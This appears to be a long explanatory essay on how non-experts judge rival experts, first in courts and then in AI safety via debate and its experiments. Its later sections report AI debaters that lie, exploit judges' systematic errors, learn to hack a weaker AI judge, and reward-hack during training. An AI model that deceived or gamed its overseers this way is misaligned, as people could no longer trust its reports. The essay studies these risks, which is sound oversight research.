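Jurors who notice a difference in the quality of expert testimony may not act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, mock jurors rated testimony based on research as stronger than two kinds of testimony based on clinical intuition. However, they also rated one kind of intuitive testimony above the other, and their verdicts did not consistently follow their ratings.

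### Cross-examination and the opposing expert

The Supreme Court expected the opposing side to expose weak testimony that got past the judge. This requires that side's lawyer to recognise a flawed study and ask about it, or to hire an expert who will explain the flaw. The jurors then have to understand the criticism and use it.

An opposing expert may not help jurors tell good research from bad. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of his research, whether the prosecution called an opposing expert, and whether that expert criticised his methods.

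Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when an opposing expert testified, whether or not the defence expert's research was good and whether or not the opposing expert addressed its methods. The jurors had become more sceptical of all expert testimony without becoming better at telling sound research from unsound.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a juror believes 70 per cent of experts with sound research and 60 per cent of those without. By the formula for weighing arguments, her belief in an expert should multiply the odds that the expert's research is sound by 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17. If hearing an opponent halves both figures, to 35 and 30 per cent, the factor is still 1.17, but she now rejects 65 per cent of the experts with sound research. If hearing an opponent halves only the second figure, the factor rises to about 2.33.

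Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three studies to find out why opposing experts fail as a safeguard. The first examined the effect of jurors' attitudes, the second examined the effect of presenting experts' credentials, and the third tested improvements meant to correct for both. She concluded that the safeguard did not work in its usual form and that her improvements needed more testing. Dillon reports that a later study by Levett and Kovera found strong evidence that opposing experts make jurors more sceptical, but only limited evidence that they make jurors more discerning.

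Another mock trial seems more encouraging. Its 155 participants heard a sexual assault case in which a forensic expert made invalid claims about hair comparison. More jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of these claims, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But the forensic testimony was invalid throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the defence expert helped jurors recognise invalid claims or just made them doubt everyone.

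*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides better evidence. In it, 192 students, in 32 juries of six, heard a recorded trial much like Bob's, in which a worker blamed colon cancer on PCBs. One expert presented a sound experiment on rats, and the other presented one that had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in an unrealistic way, and had not passed peer review. The experts had similar credentials and fees. The researchers varied which side had the better study, so that jurors who simply favoured the worker would not appear to be good at judging the evidence.

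Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak experiment. After deliberation, these jurors rated the weak expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 among the other jurors. They rated the strong expert slightly higher than the other jurors did, at 5.1 compared with 4.8, and were more confident in the verdict that the better research supported. So they became more discerning, not just more sceptical. *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) also found that cross-examination can help jurors notice a missing control group.

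Cross-examination may work better than an opposing expert because the witness has to answer the criticism himself. A juror might dismiss an opposing expert's criticism as something he was paid to say, but a witness who admits that he had no control group is speaking against his own side. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Salerno and colleagues' cross-examiner also knew exactly what was wrong with the expert's study, and a real lawyer may not.

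Talking about credentials could help a jury agree on the better-supported verdict. Jurors who already favoured the stronger research were more persuasive when they also brought up the experts' backgrounds and fees. The same arguments would presumably have helped jurors who favoured the weak expert to mislead the others. By the researchers' count, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the better-supported verdict within the half-hour allowed.

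### What makes an expert persuasive

Martire and her colleagues began by listing eight things that ought to matter to a juror: whether the field's methods work, whether the witness has training in the field, whether he has training in the particular task, how accurate he is at it, how clearly he states his opinion and its limits, what evidence he bases it on, whether other experts agree, and whether he is honest and impartial.

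They then asked potential jurors to rate an expert who identified people from the way they walk. Fifty people saw an expert who was strong in all eight respects and gave him an average of 88 out of 100 for persuasiveness. Another fifty saw a weak expert and gave him an average of 15. In a smaller study of Australian magistrates, ten gave a strong expert an average of 65, and fifteen gave an expert who was weak in four respects an average of 9.

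Lay judges can evidently use this information when someone provides it. But the researchers changed several qualities at once, so the ratings do not show which ones mattered. The experts were also either very good or very bad, whereas real trials more often have two who look respectable. In other experiments, Martire and a colleague found that people thought well of both high-quality and low-quality experts, and that likeable experts were more persuasive.

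The magistrates could also ask for more information, and nearly all their requests concerned something on the list. Only about 8 per cent concerned whether the field's methods work at all. Martire thinks this is a blind spot, and illustrates it with the comedy *My Cousin Vinny* (1992), in which an unemployed hairdresser from a family of mechanics saves two men accused of murder. She proves she knows cars by spotting a trick question, then looks at a photograph of tyre marks and says the defendants' car could not have made them. Rod Rosenstein, then the US Deputy Attorney General, praised her in a 2017 speech as proof that an expert does not need a known error rate.

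Martire points out that the witness in *My Cousin Vinny* admits that she is not an expert on tyre marks. The trick question tested her knowledge of engines, and nobody checked whether she could identify a car from its tracks. She is also completely certain, and surveys suggest that jurors, judges and lawyers prefer experts who draw firm conclusions, although real specialists tend to be more cautious. The film's audience likes her, follows her reasoning and forgets that her skill with tyre marks was never tested.

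### Brewer's coin toss

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Scott Brewer argues on philosophical grounds that jurors cannot make a reasoned choice between rival scientists. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the matter, someone gathers a dozen people who know no mathematics, lets each group address them, and has them vote. Nobody who wanted the truth would trust this procedure, and Brewer thinks it is disturbingly close to what courts do.

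Brewer considers how a juror might choose between opposing experts, and Dillon sets out Brewer's objections to each method. Brewer rules out judging the science directly and gives no weight to a convincing manner. The juror can look for contradictions and other lapses in reasoning, but few of an expert's mistakes will be obvious enough for her to see. She can compare credentials, but she needs some way of knowing which ones matter, and the experts may have equally good ones. Brewer concludes that when rival experts are sincere and about equally well qualified, a lay person will on average choose no better than by tossing a coin.

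Brewer sees a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red, nobody would accept the verdict, even if it happened to be correct. He argues that people are entitled to "intellectual due process", meaning that courts must not decide the facts of their case arbitrarily.

His conclusion covers only experts who are about equally well qualified. In many disputes one expert will have the better record or less to gain, and Goldman's criteria can then favour that expert. Some legal scholars also reject the claim that jurors are incompetent. Dillon cites Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond, who reviewed the research in 2001 and found no evidence for it.

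Salerno and colleagues' trial is a fairly direct test because they matched the experts' credentials. On a scale from 1 (complete confidence in the wrong verdict) to 22 (complete confidence in the right one), jurors who had not heard about the flaws averaged 15.3 before deliberating. Guessing at random would have averaged about 11.5. So lay people can do better than chance even when neither expert has better credentials. But the weak study had elementary faults that the testimony described in plain language. Brewer may well be right about disputes like the one over the abc conjecture, where neither side has made an obvious mistake.

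Brewer proposes putting legal authority and scientific training in the same person, for example by creating science courts with scientifically trained judges. Dillon accepts most of Brewer's account of the problem but not this solution, because the judge of a general court would need a "multitude of hats". Specialist courts avoid this difficulty by hearing one kind of case, as the Federal Circuit does with patent appeals, but a country cannot have one for every science.

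Dillon proposes that courts employ scientists from the fields that come up most often. These scientists would decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it. This would help most where a field largely agrees and one side has hired an outlier. In Bob's case, a staff toxicologist might join one side of an existing dispute, and a judge who relied on him would let whoever hired him choose the winner.

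### Neutral experts and joint hearings

A court can get some of the same benefit by appointing an expert for a single case. Learned Hand wanted this in 1901 to answer his own paradox, and federal judges have the power to do it. The main reason to do so is that payment by one side can influence even honest experts. Saks mentions an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files. The participants believed they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, and those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous.

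A court can appoint its own experts. In the 1990s, a federal judge responsible for thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists from different fields to review the research. They reported in 1998 that it did not show that implants caused connective tissue diseases.

Brewer objects that someone without the knowledge must still choose the neutral expert and then understand or trust what he says. If the water board appointed a third engineer, it would get an opinion from someone with nothing to gain. But if the profession were evenly split on how such floors fail, the board's choice of engineer would decide the matter without anyone noticing. Neutral experts may also be easier to ignore. Dillon cites a 1991 experiment in which mock jurors paid more attention to the two sides' experts than to a court-appointed one.

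Australian courts developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", that keeps both sides' experts but changes how they testify. The experts usually meet before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, and can question and answer each other while the judge leads the discussion.

The joint report could be the most useful part for a lay judge. The two engineers might agree on the depth of the cracks and the flow from the drains, and disagree only about whether the drains could cope during a flood. The board member would then have one question to pursue instead of two long reports to compare. She would still need a way to answer it, and a quick, forceful engineer might dominate the discussion, as Köhler did on German television. Judges and experts have often praised the procedure, but that does not show that it makes verdicts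 more accurate.

### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested changing the judges instead. In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (*Science*, 1967), he considered public decisions that depend on disputed science, such as whether to build a new weapon or license a technology. Officials often relied on advisers who were also advocates and mixed what they knew with what they wanted. He proposed a separate body that would settle only the scientific part and leave the decision to elected politicians. In 1976, a presidential task force that he led published a detailed plan for what people called the "science court".

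Under this plan, scientists would act as advocates for each side of a dispute. Each side would list the facts it considered important, and the other would accept or challenge each one. A panel of scientists would then hear evidence and cross-examination on the facts still in dispute. Its members would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the arguments without having taken a position on them. They would publish what they thought the evidence supported and what remained unknown, but would not recommend a policy.

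Panels like this would have been much better able than a jury to notice a confound or an evasive reply. They would still have depended on the advocates for the finer points, but a physicist judging an engineering dispute has a much smaller knowledge gap than a member of the water board does.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. A panel asked whether a spillway was safe, for instance, would have to decide how small a risk counts as safe. Whoever chose the questions could also influence the result. Others feared that politicians and the public would treat the panel's findings as final and ignore scientists who disagreed. It was also unclear whether a trial, in which each side tries to win, was a good way to find out what the evidence showed.

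Minnesota came close to trying the idea in the late 1970s, when farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land. The governor proposed a science court on the health risks, but the two sides could not agree on its terms and it never sat. The farmers also questioned whether the state needed the line and whether the power companies had any right to put it there, and a panel limited to scientific facts could not have ruled on either question. The federal government never set up a science court, but Dillon notes that legal scholars still propose new versions.

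## Having two AI systems debate before a lay judge

Kantrowitz wanted to narrow the judge's knowledge gap by choosing judges from neighbouring fields. AI developers cannot convene such a panel for every answer their raters score, and on some questions no human panel would know enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes keeping an ordinary person as the judge and training the advocates instead. Two AI systems argue before the judge, she picks a winner, and the developers reward the winning system. If honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones, the systems should learn to argue honestly, even about matters the judge could not have worked out herself.

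### The game

Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is zero-sum. The two systems can be copies of one model that practises against itself, so neither should be much stronger than the other. After training, no debate is needed, because the system can give the answer it would have opened with.

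"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge had decided partway through, she might have chosen wrongly because she had forgotten about the passport or had never heard of the expedited service. She does not have to compare every advantage and disadvantage of the two places, because the debate follows a single chain of objections through a very large number of possible arguments. If both sides argue as well as they can, the outcome of that chain is evidence about the whole question, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

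The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If every false answer has a weakness that an opponent can find and the judge can recognise, a debater who lies will lose, and a system trained to win will stop lying. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

Each system chooses which answer to defend, unlike a lawyer in a trial, and both may choose the same one. Exposing one flaw in the opponent's argument is enough to win, whereas speakers in a debating contest lose marks for leaving an opponent's points unanswered. Without this rule, a system could win by making more claims than its opponent has room to answer. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find the rule unnatural, and may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after learning that the same speaker's other point was misleading.

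### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for optimism from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time grows manageably as the question gets longer. The problems that such a program can solve by itself form the class P. If a more powerful system gives it an answer, the program can also check solutions that it might never have found, as a person can check a completed sudoku much faster than she could solve it. The problems whose solutions it can check this way form the class NP.

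Letting an opponent object to the answer further widens the range of questions the judge can decide, and each additional reply widens it more. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit.

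For example, suppose two AI systems debate how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but cannot test a million of them. One system states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half whose count is wrong. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range adds only one round. If the first system told the truth at the start, the opponent cannot win, because the count will turn out right in whichever half it disputes.

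The result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in its small task, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The opponent in the example helps only because it knows which half is wrong. The question must also divide into steps that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They add that the halving method fails for simulations that involve chance, because a dishonest system could choose a series of random events that are each plausible but together lead to an outcome that would almost never happen.

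The spillway dispute may not divide into checkable steps either. The engineers might trace their disagreement to whether this trickle looks normal for drains of this age, and the board member cannot test that the way a program tests a number.

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding it. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If both sides accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, a judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what these terms mean. But people often reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody has reduced to rules, and Irving and colleagues accept that questions that require such reasoning are hard to debate before a judge who lacks the concepts. Real debaters also have limited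 computing power, so they may produce obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

### How good the judge has to be

The mathematics suggests that once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. Nobody has shown that people are good enough judges. In a 2019 essay, Irving and Askell suggested that debate helps judges above a threshold of ability and harms those below it.

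Suppose, with invented figures, that the board member answers 60 of 100 engineering questions correctly without help. Two very strong systems then debate each question, and the dishonest one tries to steer the debate towards a point she cannot assess. If it succeeds on 20 questions and loses the rest, she gets 80 right. If it succeeds on 60, she gets 40 right, which is worse than if she had ignored the debates. Weaker debaters would miss some of the decisive points on both sides, so her score would stay closer to 60. Stronger debaters could therefore help one judge and harm another. They could also help the same judge on one subject and harm her on another, and an average over both subjects would hide the difference.

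Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, could put people below the threshold. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies that include taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who prove good at judging, and training judges. It may also be enough to know which questions people judge badly and avoid relying on their verdicts on those questions.

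### What a fair test needs

To test the central claim, researchers usually make one side defend the wrong answer, which the original game does not do. A judge may then pick the right side for reasons unrelated to the arguments, so experimenters take several precautions.

A debater who speaks second can tailor its statement to the first speaker's. Researchers can prevent this by having both sides write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The order on the page may still influence the judge, so they also present each debate with the sides swapped. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this order strongly affected some AI judges. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was right 83 per cent of the time when the true side came first and 42 per cent when it came second, so testing it only with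 the true side first would have made it look like a good judge.

When the debaters can see a document that the judge cannot, a program can check that each quotation matches the text. The judge then knows the quotations are genuine, although a debater may still pick misleading ones. Verified quotations help more when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks the expertise to understand it.

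Some judges already know the answer, so researchers can have people answer unaided, or record each judge's answer and confidence before the debate. The earlier answers also let researchers count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled, which a final score would not separate.

Comparing debate with unaided judging shows whether the whole procedure helps. A second comparison is with a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues considered this comparison too weak, and some researchers use "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself.

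### When the judge lacks a fact

In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so researchers had trouble finding debaters that understood more than the judge. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, and described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

In one experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels of ink, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, one side claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge then chose the honest side's digit 88.9 per cent of the time. Part of the gain may come from choosing between two digits instead of ten, although the experimenters let the dishonest side use whichever false digit worked best. When the dishonest side did not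 have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest side won 74.4 per cent of the time.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. These lies were hard to refute because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest side could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a blank where an 8 would have a line.

Early results with people were less encouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate on hard questions about long texts. Julian Michael and his colleagues had better results in 2023 with debaters who had read a text and judges who had not. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues used AI debaters that could show judges verified quotes. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared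 with 60 per cent without help, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy.

In the successful experiments, the answer was in the text, and a debater could quote it to a judge who would understand it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakened when judges could see the passage themselves. This suggests that part of the gain came from debaters finding the evidence. The board member would get the same kind of help from an engineer who showed her the maintenance log.

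### When the judge lacks more than a fact

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and his colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything relevant. Strong AI models debated and weaker ones judged. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues report that debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, as the threshold idea would predict. They report that this could also happen when the judge and the debaters were the same model, which the threshold idea does not obviously explain. AI judges may simply be unused to judging debates, since they are trained largely to answer questions directly.

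Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had human judges assess claims about Covid-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. They screened 650 people and recruited 34 with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge assessed several claims from a set of 121, such as one about how well cloth masks work. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

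The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. The final difference of 10.1 points was statistically significant. It was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not significant.

The opponent in a debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. These judges gave up a right answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 per cent of sessions in both formats.

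When the consultant had no opponent, judges were poor at telling when to change their minds. If it contradicted them, they switched 75 per cent of the time when they were wrong and 51 per cent of the time when they were right. By the formula for weighing arguments, a judge's switch multiplied the odds that the consultant was right by only about 1.5. Judges switched after being contradicted in roughly 133 sessions, and ended up right in about 62 of them, or 47 per cent.

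Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The judges' confidence was therefore slightly informative after debate and misleading after consultancy.

The judges had all lived through the pandemic and most had opinions about it, so they were not complete outsiders. The debaters also had sources that the judges had not read. The experiment therefore mixed an information gap, a knowledge gap and the judges' reluctance to change their minds.

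### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people would have weaker beliefs, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including exascale computers, lab-grown embryo models and mirror life (organisms that scientists might one day build from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements to match. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have developed them. In one of the specific pairs, one statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other is that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

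The study includes 507 people in five experiments. Each participant said which general statement they believed, chose between two specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate experiments, they then read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The copies wrote simultaneously, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one debate, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

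| Procedure | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the question again, 19 changed a wrong answer to a right one and 4 did the opposite. The improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028).

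The group started below 50 per cent because the researchers chose samples in which about half of the participants believed the false general statement, and wrote each false specific statement to fit that belief. Only 9 of the 45 people with the false belief (20 per cent) chose the right specific statement at first, compared with 29 of the other 47 (about 62 per cent). Balancing the samples let the researchers see judges change their minds in both directions, but it also gave debate many mistaken judges to correct. A gain of 16 points from 41 per cent therefore does not imply an equal gain for a group that started at 70 per cent.

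A final score of 57.6 per cent is also far from reliable, since 39 of the 92 judges were wrong after reading the debate. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers out of 92 about 9 per cent of the time, so the final score alone is only weak evidence that the judges beat chance. Those who began with the false belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

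The experiment also does not clearly establish that debate beats consultancy. The debate group improved significantly and the consultancy group did not, but that does not show a significant difference between them. Comparing their final scores, 53 of 92 for debate and 39 of 80 for consultancy, gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, but this favours debate partly because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The consultancy group was also less balanced, with 48 people who held the true belief and 32 who held the false one.

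Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, although their accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in debate. After a debate, more confident answers were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate results with those from people who went on to discuss the question, and found that 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Only about 28 per cent of the judges were that confident.

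After the debate, the researchers also asked 89 people a different question on the same topic, to test whether what they had learned carried over. These judges' final score was 58.4 per cent, close to the others' but not significantly above chance.

The questions test only part of a knowledge gap. A judge who knew nothing about aviation could understand the claim that a government had banned certain flights, but she didn't know whether it was true. The debaters had no verified document to prove it to her, so she had to decide which account sounded more plausible. That is hard, but it is different from not knowing what a trickle of water implies about a drain. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks are structurally simple and that no domain experts checked the statements. A specialist might dispute a few of them. For example, one of the general statements labeled true says that 3D printing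 has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

### When a critic is worth hearing

Debate gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which was not significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The researchers suspect that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so the debate added little and could confuse them.

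Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. They scored judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

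Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in the other two pairings checked less often even without a critic, and less still with one. In one of those pairings, the judge checked its reasoning in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, because it treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. A better critic and a judge that checks were either both present or both absent in every pairing, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

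A lay judge may have trouble meeting both conditions. The more the critic's knowledge exceeds hers, the more she could gain from listening, but the harder it is for her to check what the critic says. The board member can check an objection about a missing maintenance record. But if the second engineer objects that the first has misjudged the water pressure, she has only his word for it, unless he can reduce the objection to something she can verify.

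Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The board might therefore learn nearly as much from having one independent engineer review the first report as from staging a debate. But the judges in this result were AI systems and the tasks had checkable answers, and a person who cannot follow an objection the first time may need the reply.

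### Juries and judge hacking

The best result in the Carro study came from combining judges' votes. The researchers sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. Members of each group had read about the same question but never met as a group. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised the share of correct group verdicts from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A simple majority was correct in 62.5 per cent of groups, only two fewer, so the experiment could detect little benefit from the weighting itself.

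The weighted vote was right in 86 per cent of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in 44 per cent of groups where most had started with the false one. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but preserves the ones people share. If three independent judges are each right 58 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 62 per cent of the time. If each is right only 44 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 41 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

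Discussion did not help the way voting did. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues had people talk in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy had risen from 52 to 63 per cent after the debate. It was 62 per cent after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Panels of copies of one AI model did worse when they had to reach a consensus, mainly because members with the right answer changed it to agree with the others. Panels of seven varied models did improve through discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent, but the researchers also gave those judges different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

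Shared errors matter even more when a system trains on the verdicts. Suppose a judge wrongly rewards a lie in 5 per cent of debates, at random. Lying then loses 95 per cent of the time, and training should discourage it. Now suppose she makes the same number of mistakes, but always when a debater cites a table of official-looking figures. A system that discovers this can cite such a table in every debate and win with any claim. Her average accuracy would be the same in both cases until the system found the weakness.

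In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris and his colleagues argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries whose members make different errors might reduce the risk. They expect larger juries not to help when the members share a bias, as happened in the uniform AI panels. They also say a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could learn to make, not just do well on average. The Carro experiments measured only average performance, because the researchers assigned each debater its claim and did not let it search for one that would fool the judges.

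Adding an opponent does not by itself keep a lay judge from being misled. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts even though the other side could reply.

### Training systems by debate

Irving and colleagues warned that two systems might both learn to be honest during training, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the opponent might prevent such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed it. They also admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", but argued that rewarding both sides for apparent honesty would be worse, because the two could agree on the same lie.

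Samuel Arnesen and his colleagues reported in 2024 that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026 a team led by Zachary Kenton published *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted, and RLAIF means training a model on another AI system's ratings. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF.

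In another 2026 experiment, L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The debaters' answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the hacking.

Both 2026 experiments used AI models as judges, so they do not show what would happen if a system trained for a long time on the verdicts of lay people. The people in the Carro study faced debaters that had not practised persuading them in particular, and 42 per cent of those who judged a debate alone still got the answer wrong. Khan's more persuasive debaters helped human judges, but those judges had verified quotes to rely on. For a question like the board's, where the dispute is over what the evidence implies, a more persuasive debater might help the judge or might only be better at exploiting what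 she doesn't know.

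## Breaking an argument into steps the judge can check

The board member cannot work out whether the spillway would survive a flood, but she could settle some of the smaller questions the answer depends on, such as whether the contractor finished cleaning the drains. Recursive debate narrows a large question to a small one. One debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, and the opponent picks the one that looks false. The first debater then supports that claim in the same way. They continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. The prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues has this form, with claims about ranges of numbers.

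*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a long change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the writer goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes the step that calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can look up the version number without having read the program.

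A judge may need to read very little of such a debate. Suppose one debater writes out a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, each of which combines two earlier results by a simple logical rule, and the opponent identifies a wrong step. The judge reads 20 bits (yes-or-no symbols) to learn which step, just as 20 halvings were enough in the prime-counting debate. She reads three more for that step's result and the two results it combines. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit to what she reads.

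Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general version of this. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They say the judge must read about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however hard the problem. That is probably too low for the hardest problems, since the theorem allows any fixed multiple of the logarithm.

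Like the 2018 result, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. No one yet knows whether debates between real language models need so few judgments.

### Human debaters and physics puzzles

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one, before a judge who found the physics confusing. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried debates about a text the judge could not see, but chose physics because the judge would lack the concepts as well as the facts.

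The aim was for judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. Unstructured debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges spending about an hour on each. The dishonest debater could usually avoid the weak part of his argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a question of his own.

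The team replaced free discussion with rounds. In each round, both debaters support their answers at the same time, using two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the opponent's argument, and the opponent concedes or contests each objection. The next round covers only one of the contested objections, and the judge decides the debate based on the last round. A debater therefore gains nothing by changing the subject. While testing the rules, the team let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue, so that the rules had to work under unfavorable conditions.

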